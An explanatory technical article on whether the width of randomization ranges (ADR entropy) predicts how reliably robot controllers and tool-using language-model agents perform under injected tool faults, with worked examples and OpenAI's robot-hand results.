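# Randomization range width as a measure of learned robustness in agents

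## Fault ranges, mastery and reliability

Randomization range width measures how varied the conditions were in which a machine-learning system learned its task. The measure comes from robotics, where engineers who train a robot's controller in a simulator often vary settings such as surface friction or object size so that the controller does not come to depend on any single value. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI let the ranges of these settings grow as the controller improved. They reported the final width as a single number, ADR entropy, the average logarithm of the widths. Controllers trained with wider ranges did better on a physical robot hand.

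Language models now book, buy and file things by calling software tools, which can break. Some developers have started to train and test these agents on tools that they break on purpose. These agents therefore also have randomization ranges, which raises the question of whether the width of those ranges predicts how often an agent will succeed once people rely on it.

### A booking agent and its faults

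A tool-using agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling software tools and reading their replies. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) includes a small test environment for travel-booking agents, with four tools: search_flights, hold_flight, confirm_booking and get_itinerary. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger called Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300. The attempt succeeds only if the cheaper flight ends up with a confirmed reservation in Bob's name, regardless of what the agent tells the customer.

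Many things can go wrong here that are not the agent's fault. The search may time out. The booking tool may return an error because too many requests have arrived at once. The search results may be cut off, with the 300 flight missing from the end of the list, so that the agent books the 500 flight with no sign of a problem. Such faults occur in ordinary software. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ties every fault in its test set to a public bug report or a published study. One report describes a widely used client library that set no time limit by default, so a slow tool could hang an agent indefinitely.

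Dependability engineers use "failure" for the wrong behaviour that a client sees and "fault" for its underlying cause. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that a tool's failure is an external fault from the agent's perspective. The agent's perspective matters here, so "fault" means anything wrong with a tool, and "failure" means a task that the agent did not complete. Fault injection means deliberately making tools fail, in a controlled way, to see how the agent responds.

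Each fault can have a numerical severity, λ, such as the share of calls that time out, the length of a delay in seconds, or the fraction of a reply that goes missing. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, corrupted numerical replies by moving them 20 to 60 percent from their true value, which is also a severity. When several disturbances operate at once, λ is a list with one entry for each.

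Gupta defines three levels of λ, at which 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5% of tool calls go wrong. These rates are per call, and a booking takes several calls. If a booking takes five calls and faults occur independently, the chance of at least one fault is 32%, 62% and 80% at the three levels. The mix of faults also changes between levels. The lightest level consists of timeouts, slow replies and empty replies, while the heaviest includes hard rate limits, which retrying will not clear. A drop in success from one level to the next could therefore come from more faults or from more severe ones.

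Whether a retry can fix a fault matters as much as how often the fault occurs. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout works half the time, while a retry after a malformed reply always returns the same corruption. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) added a retry rule to the weakest of their five agents, and its success under timeout errors rose from as few as 30% of cases to 100%. When the tools returned stale data, success stayed at three or four cases in ten whatever remedy they tried. If one agent gets timeouts on a tenth of its calls and another gets week-old prices on a tenth, they have the same λ but quite different problems, so a severity scale is meaningful only for a stated kind of fault.

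### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is training in many versions of an environment whose settings are drawn at random from chosen ranges. Before the technique had this name, Jakobi (1997) observed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that no simulator copies the world exactly, so a controller that learns in one may exploit some accident of the simulation and fail on the real robot. Instead of pursuing accuracy, Jakobi deliberately varied the simulation so that controllers could succeed reliably only if they relied on real features of the world and tolerated errors in how the simulator modelled those features. Controllers from these crude simulations worked on two physical robots, one of which had to steer towards a triangle and ignore a square under very noisy conditions.

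Deep learning revived the approach. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, then flew it through real buildings. The training used no real images. The drone still hit things sometimes, but it did better than the baseline methods. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table from a camera image. They randomized the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights, the number of distracting objects (up to ten) and the position of the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be one more variation. This narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it, with an average error of about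 1.5 centimetres on real photographs and 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation.

People had to choose the ranges in all this work. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system first, so that random variations around it will cover the real system. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) notes that too much randomization makes learning difficult and too little hinders transfer to the robot.

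Automatic domain randomization (ADR) sets the width of each randomization range during training, so people don't have to choose it. Training starts in a single environment with fixed settings. ADR then widens a range when the agent does well at its edge and narrows it when the agent does badly there. For instance, the simulated Rubik's cube starts at one size and later varies over a growing range of sizes.

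Zhou and colleagues extend the parallel to tools, comparing temporary tool errors to a robot's imperfect motors and noisy text to its noisy sensors. For the booking agent, domain randomization could mean drawing a separate timeout rate between zero and 20% for each practice booking. This range is simpler than a range of cube sizes in robotics, which can widen in both directions. A timeout rate cannot fall below zero, so its range can widen only at the upper end.

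### Success, mastery and reliability

The success function s(λ) is the probability that the agent completes a task at fault severity λ. A severity at the edge of a range counts as mastered if the agent's performance there reaches the success threshold t. The mastered range is the set of severities that the agent's ranges cover after training has widened them using this test.

The table gives invented figures for a booking agent in a setting where the only faults are timeouts. The last two columns describe two websites that might use the agent, one with steady tools and one with overloaded tools.

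| Share of calls that time out (λ) | Success s(λ) | Share of bookings, steady site | Share of bookings, overloaded site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 80% | 8% | 30% |
| 30% | 60% | 2% | 30% |

Suppose training widens the range in steps of ten percentage points and the threshold t is 80%. The range grows to 20% and stops there, because at 30% the agent completes only 60% of its bookings. The same agent would have mastered timeouts only up to 10% with t at 90%, and the whole table with t at 60%, so a width means very little if it is reported without its threshold. The mastered range also includes only severities reached in training, and an agent may cope well with severities that its training never reached.

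The last two columns are deployment distributions. A deployment distribution, q(λ), gives how often each severity occurs where the agent is used. Reliability is the probability of success in use, which is s(λ) averaged over q(λ):

R = Σ q(λ) · s(λ)

with an integral in place of the sum when severity varies continuously. On the steady site this comes to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 92.1%. On the overloaded site it comes to 79%. The agent and its mastered range are the same in both places.

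This definition is a narrower version of the classical one in engineering, where reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical definition transfers to AI agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of demands to average over. Rabanser and colleagues instead measure twelve separate properties of behaviour.

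The objection is a good one, but q(λ) requires only the frequency of a named fault for a known kind of task, not a full account of everything an agent might meet. A company that runs a booking agent can count timeouts in its logs. However, services change, so last month's count may be out of date. Some faults also can't be counted from logs, since a stale price looks just like a fresh one. Agents often miss these faults too. In Kraishan's experiments, agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% where nothing was wrong.

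### Failure without a fault

The agent in the table fails one booking in twenty when every tool works. Real agents also fail without injected faults. In Gupta's tests, travel tasks had a pass rate of 87.5% under these conditions, while the simpler scheduling tasks passed every time. These figures come from a handful of tasks and from models that are now old. Some of the travel failures happened because the agents did not supply payment information when they confirmed the booking, which a retry rule or a more reliable server would not have fixed.

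Some failures of this sort recur on every attempt. Others occur only on some attempts, because a language model ordinarily picks each word at random from a set of weighted options, so two runs of the same task can diverge early. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with this sampling turned off (a temperature of zero) wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still differed between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the changing load on shared servers.

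Kraishan measured how much an agent's results vary between runs even without faults. Across six models and 24 multi-step tasks, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan then injected a single fault per run and checked how often the result matched a clean run. When a tool disappeared, the match rate fell to 39.9%. With timeouts, renamed parameters or corrupted values, it stayed within the variation between clean runs. Running each task once with a timeout and once without, and attributing every difference to the timeout, would therefore have greatly overstated its effect. Match rates do not translate directly into success rates, because a match requires every recorded field to be the same, and two different end states might both satisfy a customer. The test was also mild, since each fault occurred only once and later calls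 worked normally.

Tool failures are also random. A 20% timeout rate sets how often calls fail, but not which ones. A timeout on the first search delays the booking agent by a few seconds, whereas a timeout on confirm_booking may leave it unable to tell whether Bob has a seat. Iannillo and colleagues control this randomness by drawing faults from a seeded sequence, so the same seed and the same history of tool calls produce the same faults. Their runs still do not repeat exactly, because the models' outputs also vary. The success function averages over both sources of randomness, so estimating even one value of s(λ) takes many runs.

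The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) uses "consistency" for stability when the same task is repeated and "robustness" for stability when inputs or surroundings change. An agent can have either without the other. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults with a probability of 0.2 and score robustness to them as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at one. An agent that fails half its tasks in both conditions therefore gets a perfect score.

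### The question and three ways to measure

Mastering a wider range of faults may make an agent only slightly more reliable in use. Suppose that further training lifts the booking agent's success at a 30% timeout rate from 60% to 80%, so that its mastered range now covers the whole table, and that nothing else changes. Its reliability rises by six percentage points on the overloaded site, from 79% to 85%, but by only 0.4 points on the steady site. In practice, other things might change too. Training on hard cases might teach the agent habits that help on easy ones, or it might make the agent so cautious that it fails at bookings it used to complete, and only experiments can show which.

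Three candidate measures of learned robustness are range width, repeated-trial consistency and severity curves. Range width is a single number for how far the agent's randomization ranges grew during training. Repeated-trial consistency, usually reported as pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. A severity curve plots the agent's success rate against fault severity. Range width takes the least extra work for anyone who already trains with ADR, because training produces it as a by-product, while the other two require new tests of the finished agent.

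## Computing the width of the range an agent has mastered

ADR widens a range only after the agent passes a test at the range's edge, so the final width depends on the details of that test. Akkaya and colleagues tested a simulated robot hand that turns a block or a Rubik's cube to one target position after another. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the hand drops the object, runs out of time on a target, or reaches 50 targets in a row. The score is the number of targets reached.

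### How ADR moves a boundary

The settings of the first environment come from measurements of the physical robot. The lower and upper boundaries of each range start at the same value, so every range has zero width. ADR then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one setting at random, and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper boundary.
2. Fix the setting at that boundary, and draw all the other settings at random from their current ranges.
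3. Run an episode and store the score in a buffer that belongs to that boundary.
4. Once the buffer holds m scores, average them and empty the buffer.
5. If the average is at or above an upper threshold, t_H, move the boundary outward by a step Δ. If it is at or below a lower threshold, t_L, move the boundary inward by Δ. Otherwise leave it where it is.

OpenAI used a buffer of 240 scores, a step of 0.02, an upper threshold of 20 targets and a lower threshold of 10. About half of all episodes were boundary tests of this kind. In the other half, ADR drew every setting from its current range, and the hand learned from both.

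Because one failure ends the episode, averaging 20 successes out of a possible 50 requires a high success rate on each target. If the hand had the same independent chance of reaching each target, it would need about a 96% chance per target to average 20, and about 91% to average 10. OpenAI also used ADR to train the vision model that located the cube from camera images, with percentages as the thresholds. A range widened when more than 70% of test images met every accuracy target, such as an orientation error under 5 degrees and a position error under 5 millimetres, and narrowed when fewer than 30% did.

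The success threshold t is ADR's upper threshold, t_H. The gap between ADR's two thresholds stops a boundary from jumping back and forth, but it also lets performance at the final boundary lie anywhere between them. The boundary also moves after a pass, so it ends up one step beyond the last value at which the agent passed. This hardly matters with steps of 0.02, but it does with large steps. For example, the booking agent from the earlier table completes 80% of its bookings when 20% of calls time out and 60% when 30% do. With thresholds of 80% and 50% and steps of ten percentage points, ADR would move the boundary from 20% to 30% and leave it there, because 60% falls between the thresholds, even though the agent never passed at 30%. A developer who takes steps this large should report the last value at which the agent passed.

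Later teams have changed the details. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a different robot hand to turn a cube, using a buffer of 256 scores and thresholds of 20 and 5. They also chose a separate step size for each setting. This took more tuning but made training more stable and avoided OpenAI's step of first converting the settings to a common scale.

ADR needs a lot of data because each boundary test can move only one boundary. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), Tiboni, Klink and colleagues suspect that this is why ADR did worse than their own method, which uses every training episode to adjust all the ranges at once.

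### From ranges to a single number

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. When ADR draws a setting uniformly from a range of width w, the probability density is 1/w throughout the range, and the entropy is

−∫ (1/w) log(1/w) dλ = log w

where the integral runs over the range. ADR draws the settings independently, so their entropies add up. Dividing by the number of settings, d, gives ADR entropy:

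H = (1/d) Σ log(high − low)

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is nats per dimension, or npd. Raising e to the power H gives the geometric mean of the widths, which serves as a typical width. Among OpenAI's controllers for the block task, the one trained with the widest randomization had an ADR entropy of 0.393 npd, or a typical width of 1.48. The one trained with the narrowest had an entropy of −0.881 npd, which is negative because its typical width, 0.41, is below one.

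The physical meaning of a width of 1.48 depends on how OpenAI defined its settings. Most are plain numbers that a formula converts into a physical quantity. For a setting λ, the cube's size is its normal size times e^(0.15λ), its sliding friction is its normal value times e^λ, and its rolling friction is its normal value times e^(2λ). With a range of width 1.48, the largest cube is therefore 25% bigger than the smallest, the strongest sliding friction is 4.4 times the weakest, and the strongest rolling friction is 19 times the weakest.

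The score depends on those multipliers, which the engineers chose. By the end of training on the block task, the block's size ranged from 46 to 64 millimetres. On OpenAI's scale this is a width of about 2.2, which contributes 0.79 to the sum of logarithms. If the multiplier were 0.3 instead of 0.15, the same range would have half the width and contribute 0.10. The width would contribute 2.89 if it were measured in millimetres (18) and −4.02 if it were measured in metres (0.018).

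Comparing two agents' scores is safer than interpreting a single score. If both agents have the same settings in the same units, changing the units adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between them stays the same. OpenAI's scores of 0.393 and −0.881 differ by 1.274, and e^1.274 is 3.6, so the typical range of the higher-scoring controller was 3.6 times as wide as the other's. *EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses npd to compare several methods for training a robot hand, with the randomization held at −0.5 npd, a typical width of 0.61. The comparison works because all the methods train on the same task with the same settings. A score of −0.5 from another laboratory, with other settings, might correspond to a much easier or much harder environment.

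### Measuring an agent that did not train with ADR

OpenAI wanted to compare its ADR controllers with one trained on fixed ranges that engineers had set by hand. That controller had no ADR entropy to compare. The team froze it so it could no longer learn, then ran ADR on it. The ranges widened wherever the frozen controller passed the boundary test, and the team recorded the entropy once the ranges stopped changing. The entropy was −0.348 npd on the block task and −0.569 npd on the Rubik's cube, which correspond to typical widths of 0.71 and 0.57.

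Akkaya and colleagues call these figures upper bounds. A frozen run continues until the ranges can grow no further, whereas an ADR controller's score is only how far its ranges had grown when training ended or a snapshot was taken. The ADR controller might have coped with wider ranges. The comparison therefore probably favors the controller with hand-set ranges, and it would be fairer to freeze both.

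Because the agent is frozen while width is measured, width can be used to test any finished agent, including a tool-using agent that wasn't trained with ADR. The tester needs to control the tools but not the model's weights. The model version, the instructions and any retry rules have to stay fixed, because changing any of them could change the result. Testing starts with no faults, and only the upper boundaries move.

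Measuring the width can take many runs. Suppose an agent ends with a timeout probability of up to 0.3, a delay of up to 20 seconds and up to half of each reply missing, and the tester moves these boundaries in steps of 0.02, one second and 0.05. Reaching them takes 45 moves, each requiring a full buffer of runs, plus one last buffer at each boundary to show that it has stopped. With OpenAI's buffer of 240 runs, the total is 11,520 runs even if no boundary has to move back. A buffer of 20 would reduce this to 960.

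Small buffers, however, tend to make an agent look more robust than it is. A frozen agent cannot improve, so if a boundary moves past a point where the agent's true success rate is below the upper threshold, it has moved by chance. Suppose the agent completes 75% of its tasks at some boundary and the upper threshold is 80%. The agent will pass about 41% of the time with a buffer of 20 runs and about 4% of the time with a buffer of 240. ADR also keeps testing, so with buffers of 20 the chance of at least one lucky pass in three tries is 80%. After a lucky pass, the boundary will not move back in until the average drops to the lower threshold.

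Even with large buffers, two runs of ADR may end with different ranges. Handa and colleagues report that the result can depend on the order in which the ranges grow, because ADR adjusts each range separately and has no model of how the settings interact. It may widen one range at the expense of another. Partly for this reason, they ran ADR separately on each of their eight processors, which gave them eight sets of ranges for one controller. Someone measuring a frozen booking agent could likewise repeat the measurement several times and report the spread.

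### Three tool faults and a misleading average

In this invented example, two developers each test a booking agent against three fault parameters: the probability that a call times out, the delay before a reply arrives, and the share of each reply that is missing.

| Setting | Agent A's range | Log width | Agent B's range | Log width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout probability | 0 to 0.3 | −1.204 | 0 to 0.03 | −3.507 |
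| Delay in seconds | 0 to 20 | 2.996 | 0 to 200 | 5.298 |
| Truncated share | 0 to 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Average (npd) | | 0.366 | | 0.366 |

If Agent A's developer records the delay in milliseconds, its range becomes 0 to 20,000 and its log width becomes 9.903. The score rises from 0.366 to 2.669 npd, and the typical width from 1.44 to 14.4, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the delay were in minutes, the score would be −0.999. None of these scores is the right one, because there is no natural way to decide how many seconds of delay are equivalent to one percentage point of timeouts.

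The choice of units also affects the result in robotics. In *DeXtreme*, the range for the lag before the robot hand carries out a command grew to between 0 and 1.5 time steps, which contributes 0.41 to the sum of log widths. A time step is a thirtieth of a second, so in seconds the same range is 0 to 0.05 and would contribute −3.00. Handa and colleagues call npd a "rough proxy" for the amount of randomization and note that it does not adjust each setting for difficulty.

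Dividing by the number of settings stops the score from growing just because someone has added more settings, but it doesn't account for differences in the settings' units or difficulty. Akkaya and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the division allows comparison between environments with different settings.

Averaging can hide a weakness such as Agent B's low tolerance for timeouts. Agent B tolerates delays ten times as long as Agent A does, but a timeout rate only a tenth as high, and these differences cancel exactly in the average. But nobody waits 200 seconds for a flight search, and timeout rates above 3% are common. In the earlier example, at least a tenth of calls time out during 30% of bookings on the steady website and 80% on the overloaded one. Agent A has mastered all of those conditions, and Agent B has mastered none of them.

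The cancellation happens because a change in a logarithm depends only on the ratio between the old and new values. With three settings, doubling any one range adds 0.231 to the score, whether the timeout range widens from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. An agent can therefore earn a high score by becoming extremely tolerant of a fault that rarely occurs.

A range of zero width causes a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If Agent A could not cope with any truncation, its score would be minus infinity, no matter how well it handled timeouts and delays. Leaving truncation out of the average would raise the score to 0.896, which is higher than the 0.366 Agent A earned when it could cope with half of a reply missing. Substituting a tiny width does not help much either, because the score then mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of a small number. A truncation range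 of 0 to 0.001 gives −1.705, and 0 to 0.0001 gives −2.473.

Some faults, such as an expired login, a renamed field or a reply in the wrong language, have no numerical order, so they have no range whose width can be measured. How often each fault occurs can still be randomized, and that frequency has a range with a width. One can also calculate an entropy for the mixture of fault types, which for four equally common types is log 4, or 1.386. But this entropy reflects the number of fault types, so averaging it with the logarithms of range widths would make little sense. Whole-number settings, such as how many calls in a row fail, are easier. *DeXtreme* handled lags measured in whole time steps by letting the boundary move smoothly, drawing a value from the range with a little noise, and rounding it.

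### How the threshold changes the width

A lower threshold allows every range to be wider. For the booking agent in the earlier table, lowering the threshold from 90% to 60% triples the timeout range, which adds 1.099 to the log width even though the agent has not changed.

Tiboni and colleagues found the same pattern in training. Their method widens the distribution of settings as far as it can while the agent still succeeds in a chosen share of all episodes. It checks success over the whole distribution, whereas ADR checks it at the boundaries. In one experiment, they trained a simulated hopping robot with success thresholds of 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 total reward. With a lower threshold, the distribution spread further and the robot's performance dropped about as far as the threshold allowed.

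A simpler experiment in the same work shows that equally capable controllers can end up with distributions of different widths. A motorized cart has to balance on a slope whose angle varies, and beyond a certain angle the motor is too weak for any controller to succeed. Tiboni and colleagues trained controllers with required success rates of 50%, 75% and 90%. The lower the required rate, the further the final distribution spread into slopes that no controller could manage. Yet all the controllers learned to balance the cart on every slope where it was physically possible.

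Developers can set a threshold relative to how well an agent does without randomization. Tiboni and colleagues set theirs at roughly 80% of the performance of a controller trained and tested under normal conditions. A relative threshold is a sensible target for training, but it would be a poor basis for comparing two finished booking agents. An agent that completes half its bookings when all the tools work would only have to complete 40% at the boundary, while one that completes 95% would have to complete 76%, so the weaker agent could easily end up with the wider ranges. To compare agents, developers should use the same absolute success rate as the threshold for both.

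### Reporting width so that others can use it

The simplest way to keep the choice of units from affecting the score is to fix a reference range for each setting in advance and report each width as a fraction of it. For the booking agents, the reference ranges might be a timeout probability of 0 to 0.5, a delay of 0 to 60 seconds and a truncated share of 0 to 1. Agent A then covers 60%, 33% and 50% of them, and its score is −0.768 npd, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 46%. Converting the delay to milliseconds doesn't change the score, because it multiplies both the width and the reference range by 1,000.

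Several robotics projects do something similar. Tiboni and colleagues give every setting finite limits and rescale it to between 0 and 1. *LocoWM* (2026) trains a walking controller on a growing range of speed commands and records each range as a fraction of the full one, in steps of a tenth. For straight-line movement, the fraction grows when the controller scores above 0.8 and shrinks when it scores below 0.5. It never falls below a tenth, so its logarithm is always finite. *LUCID* (2026) ties all its adaptive settings to one number between 0 and 1. That number is easy to read, but it cannot show that an agent copes better with one disturbance than with another.

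Rescaling alone leaves the averaging problem in place, because dividing by the references subtracts the same amount from both agents' scores, and they still tie at −0.768. A cap separates them. If tolerance beyond the reference range earns no credit, Agent B covers 6%, 100% and 50%, and its score falls to −1.169. This result depends on the reference, though. With a delay reference of 0 to 200 seconds, the cap would have no effect and both agents would score −1.169. The references should therefore come from the conditions in which people will use the agent. For example, if a website cancels any search after 60 seconds, tolerating longer delays has no value there.

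The width of each setting should always appear beside the average, because the average alone doesn't show where an agent is weak, such as Agent B's 6% coverage of the timeout range. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), which uses ADR to train a robot to pick up awkward objects, has a table with the initial value, step sizes and final range of every setting. A table like this also lets other people recalculate the average with different units or references. It should include settings that never widened, so that nobody can raise a score by leaving them out.

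An alternative is to measure coverage, the share of conditions in the reference ranges in which the agent does well enough. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* by drawing 4,096 combinations of settings uniformly from the full ranges and counting how many the controller passes. Coverage does not require the mastered conditions to form a single block around a starting point, and it does not become infinite when the agent fails completely on one setting. But it shrinks quickly as settings are added. An agent that succeeds in exactly half of each range covers an eighth of the conditions with three settings, but only about a thousandth with ten. Like a capped width, coverage depends on the reference ranges.

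A report of width also needs to state the upper and lower thresholds, the buffer size, the step sizes and the definition of success. For a booking agent, success could mean a confirmed reservation on the cheapest flight or on any flight, and the second definition would probably give much wider ranges. The test for widening the ranges in training can differ from the test for reporting results. *HORIZON* (2026) trains robots on growing ranges of physical conditions, which can widen when episodes last at least 85% of their maximum length and the robot also passes a check on how well it tracks its commands. The final evaluation uses fixed ranges and requires 95%. A developer of tool-using agents could likewise use a loose threshold to keep training progressing and a strict one for a final measurement on fixed ranges.

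## What range width predicted on real robots

The evidence that range width predicts real performance comes mainly from one laboratory's tests of a robot hand. Akkaya and colleagues trained several controllers in simulation and gave each ten attempts on the physical hand. Controllers with wider ranges did better, sometimes much better, but most of them had also trained longer.

### The block-turning test

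In the simpler of OpenAI's two tasks, the hand turns a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row. The hand reaches a target when the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of it. The simulation scores in the table are averages over 500 attempts, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Controller | ADR entropy (npd) | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
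|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (Small) | −0.881 | 0.64 days | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Hand-set ranges | at most −0.348 | 13.78 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
| ADR (Medium) | −0.135 | 4.37 days | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| ADR (Large) | 0.126 | 13.76 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| ADR (XL) | 0.305 | months | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| ADR (XXL) | 0.393 | months | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well one list of scores predicts the order of another. It replaces each score with its rank, takes the difference d between each controller's two ranks, and computes

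ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of controllers. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Entropy puts the six controllers in exactly the order of their real scores, so ρ is 1.0. Success in simulation does slightly worse. It ranks the controller with hand-set ranges fourth from the bottom, when its real score was second from the bottom, and this pushes ADR (Medium) and ADR (Large) down one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

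Both measures put the other five controllers in the right order, so entropy's advantage over simulated success comes entirely from the controller with hand-set ranges. That controller had an advantage in simulation because the simulated test drew its conditions from much the same hand-set ranges it had trained on. Its entropy is also less certain than the others' because the figure is only an upper bound. If the comparable figure were below −0.881, the rank correlation for entropy would drop to 0.94.

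The bottom three scores are also too close to rank with confidence. If their order had been reversed, which their standard errors allow, the correlation for entropy would have been 0.77. The scores for ADR (Large) and ADR (XL) also overlap within their errors. Still, the test shows fairly clearly that the three controllers with the narrowest ranges all did badly, the next two did much better, and the widest did best.

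Even the controller trained with the widest ranges was erratic. Four of its ten attempts reached the limit of 50, and two more ended at 43 and 41, but the other four ended at 13, 12, 6 and 5. Its average would have been higher without the limit, but the hand would still have dropped the block or got stuck early in four of the ten attempts.

Real performance also depends on the robot. A controller that OpenAI had trained for the same task in an earlier project averaged 18.8 successes on the physical hand. When the team reran the same controller for the 2019 work, it averaged 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the hardware and the simulator caused the drop. The controller's training ranges were the same both times, so no measure of their width could have predicted it.

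### The Rubik's cube test

For the harder task, OpenAI started each attempt with a solved Rubik's cube and had the hand scramble it by following a fixed sequence of moves. This is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube, because software works out the moves in either case. The sequence has 43 steps, with 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. If the hand finished, it would start reversing the sequence, up to a limit of 50 steps.

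Controllers trained on ranges with higher entropy again averaged more successful steps. The controller with hand-set ranges, at −0.569 npd or less, averaged 1.8 ± 0.4. An ADR controller at −0.084 npd averaged 3.8 ± 1.0. Two controllers trained for much longer, at 0.467 and 0.479 npd, averaged 17.8 ± 4.2 and 26.8 ± 4.9.

The last two controllers had ranges of almost the same width. Their entropies differ by 0.012, and e^0.012 is 1.012, so the better controller's typical range was only 1.2% wider. Its average was 51% higher, but that gap of 9 steps has a standard error of about 6.5, so it may be largely luck. If the gap is real, something other than width probably caused it. Either way, the gap is not good evidence that a slightly wider range makes a much better controller.

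The controller trained with the widest randomization ranges completed the full scramble in two of its ten attempts (20%) and at least half of it in six. A third attempt ended at 42 steps, one short of completion, so one more step would have raised the full-scramble success rate to 30%.

In these tests, cameras located the cube while sensors inside it reported the angles of its faces. OpenAI also tested the controller trained on the widest ranges with cameras supplying the face angles too. Its average fell from 26.8 to 12.8, and it never completed the scramble. The controller was the same, so its entropy was still 0.479 npd. The ranges described how much variety the controller had learned to handle, but the result also depended on the vision model that estimated the face angles.

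### Separating width from training time

ADR (Small), ADR (Medium) and ADR (Large) are the same controller at three points in a single training run. The ranges widened during the run, but the controller also got more practice, so training time would have predicted the ranking of these three as well as entropy did. The two controllers with the widest ranges came from other runs, which lasted longer and used more computing power. OpenAI also changed the network, the simulator and the learning settings during the months it spent training its best controllers.

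In one comparison, ADR (Large) and the controller with hand-set ranges both trained for just under 14 days, with the same network, learning settings and amount of hardware. The typical range of ADR (Large) was at least 1.6 times as wide. On the robot, ADR (Large) averaged 13.3 successes, compared with 2.7 for the controller with hand-set ranges. Success in simulation did not predict this difference, since the controller with hand-set ranges scored slightly higher there, 42.5 to 40.5.

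This is the best evidence from OpenAI that width matters, but the two controllers also differed in other ways. ADR widened its ranges gradually and spent about half its episodes at their edges, while the hand-set ranges stayed fixed. OpenAI also had not retuned the hand-set ranges after changing the robot. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the order of the training conditions, or hand-set ranges centred in the wrong place. On the Rubik's cube, a similar pair of controllers with equal training time also differed in range width by a factor of at least 1.6, but the gain was only from 1.8 to 3.8 steps.

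To test whether gradual widening mattered, Akkaya and colleagues took the final ranges of ADR (Small), (Medium), (Large) and (XL), fixed them, and trained a new controller from scratch on each set. Controllers learned more slowly on wider ranges. A controller trained with ADR overtook all of them and reached a high score much sooner. The team ran this comparison only in simulation, so it isn't direct evidence about the robot.

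Range width is evidence about an agent only if the agent had to pass a test at the edge of the range before the range widened. A new controller trained on the XL ranges has a training distribution of 0.305 npd from the start, before it has learned to hold a block. Similarly, a developer could give an untrained booking agent a wide range by setting the timeout range to 0–60% on the first day of training.

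### Vision models and what the controllers remembered

When OpenAI trained vision models with ADR, it randomized settings such as lighting, colours and camera position, so these models' entropies are not comparable with those of the controllers.

| Vision model | ADR entropy (npd) | Training hours | Orientation error in simulation | Orientation error on real images | Position error on real images |
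|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, hand-set ranges | not measured | 13.6 | 1.99° | 5.19° | 8.53 mm |
| Block, ADR (Small) | 0.922 | 2.5 | 2.81° | 6.99° | 8.13 mm |
| Block, ADR (Middle) | 1.151 | 3.9 | 2.73° | 6.66° | 8.14 mm |
| Block, ADR (Large) | 1.420 | 12.8 | 1.85° | 5.09° | 7.85 mm |
| Cube, hand-set ranges | not measured | 76.3 | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.47 mm |
| Cube, ADR (Small) | −0.565 | 20.9 | 5.02° | 8.93° | 7.61 mm |
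| Cube, ADR (Middle) | 0.511 | 30.6 | 15.68° | 8.44° | 7.30 mm |
| Cube, ADR (Large) | 0.806 | 75.1 | 15.76° | 7.48° | 6.24 mm |

In both tasks, the ADR models' orientation errors on real images fell as entropy rose. For the cube, however, orientation errors in simulation tripled as the ranges widened, because ADR was producing harder images. Choosing the cube model with the lowest simulated orientation error would have selected the one of the three that did worst on real images.

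In these tests, ADR's wider ranges improved only slightly on reasonable hand-set ones when training time was about equal. The largest ADR model reduced the orientation error from 5.19° to 5.09° for the block, and from 7.81° to 7.48° for the cube. Training without randomization was far worse. A cube model trained this way had an orientation error of 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° on real images, about what random guessing would give.

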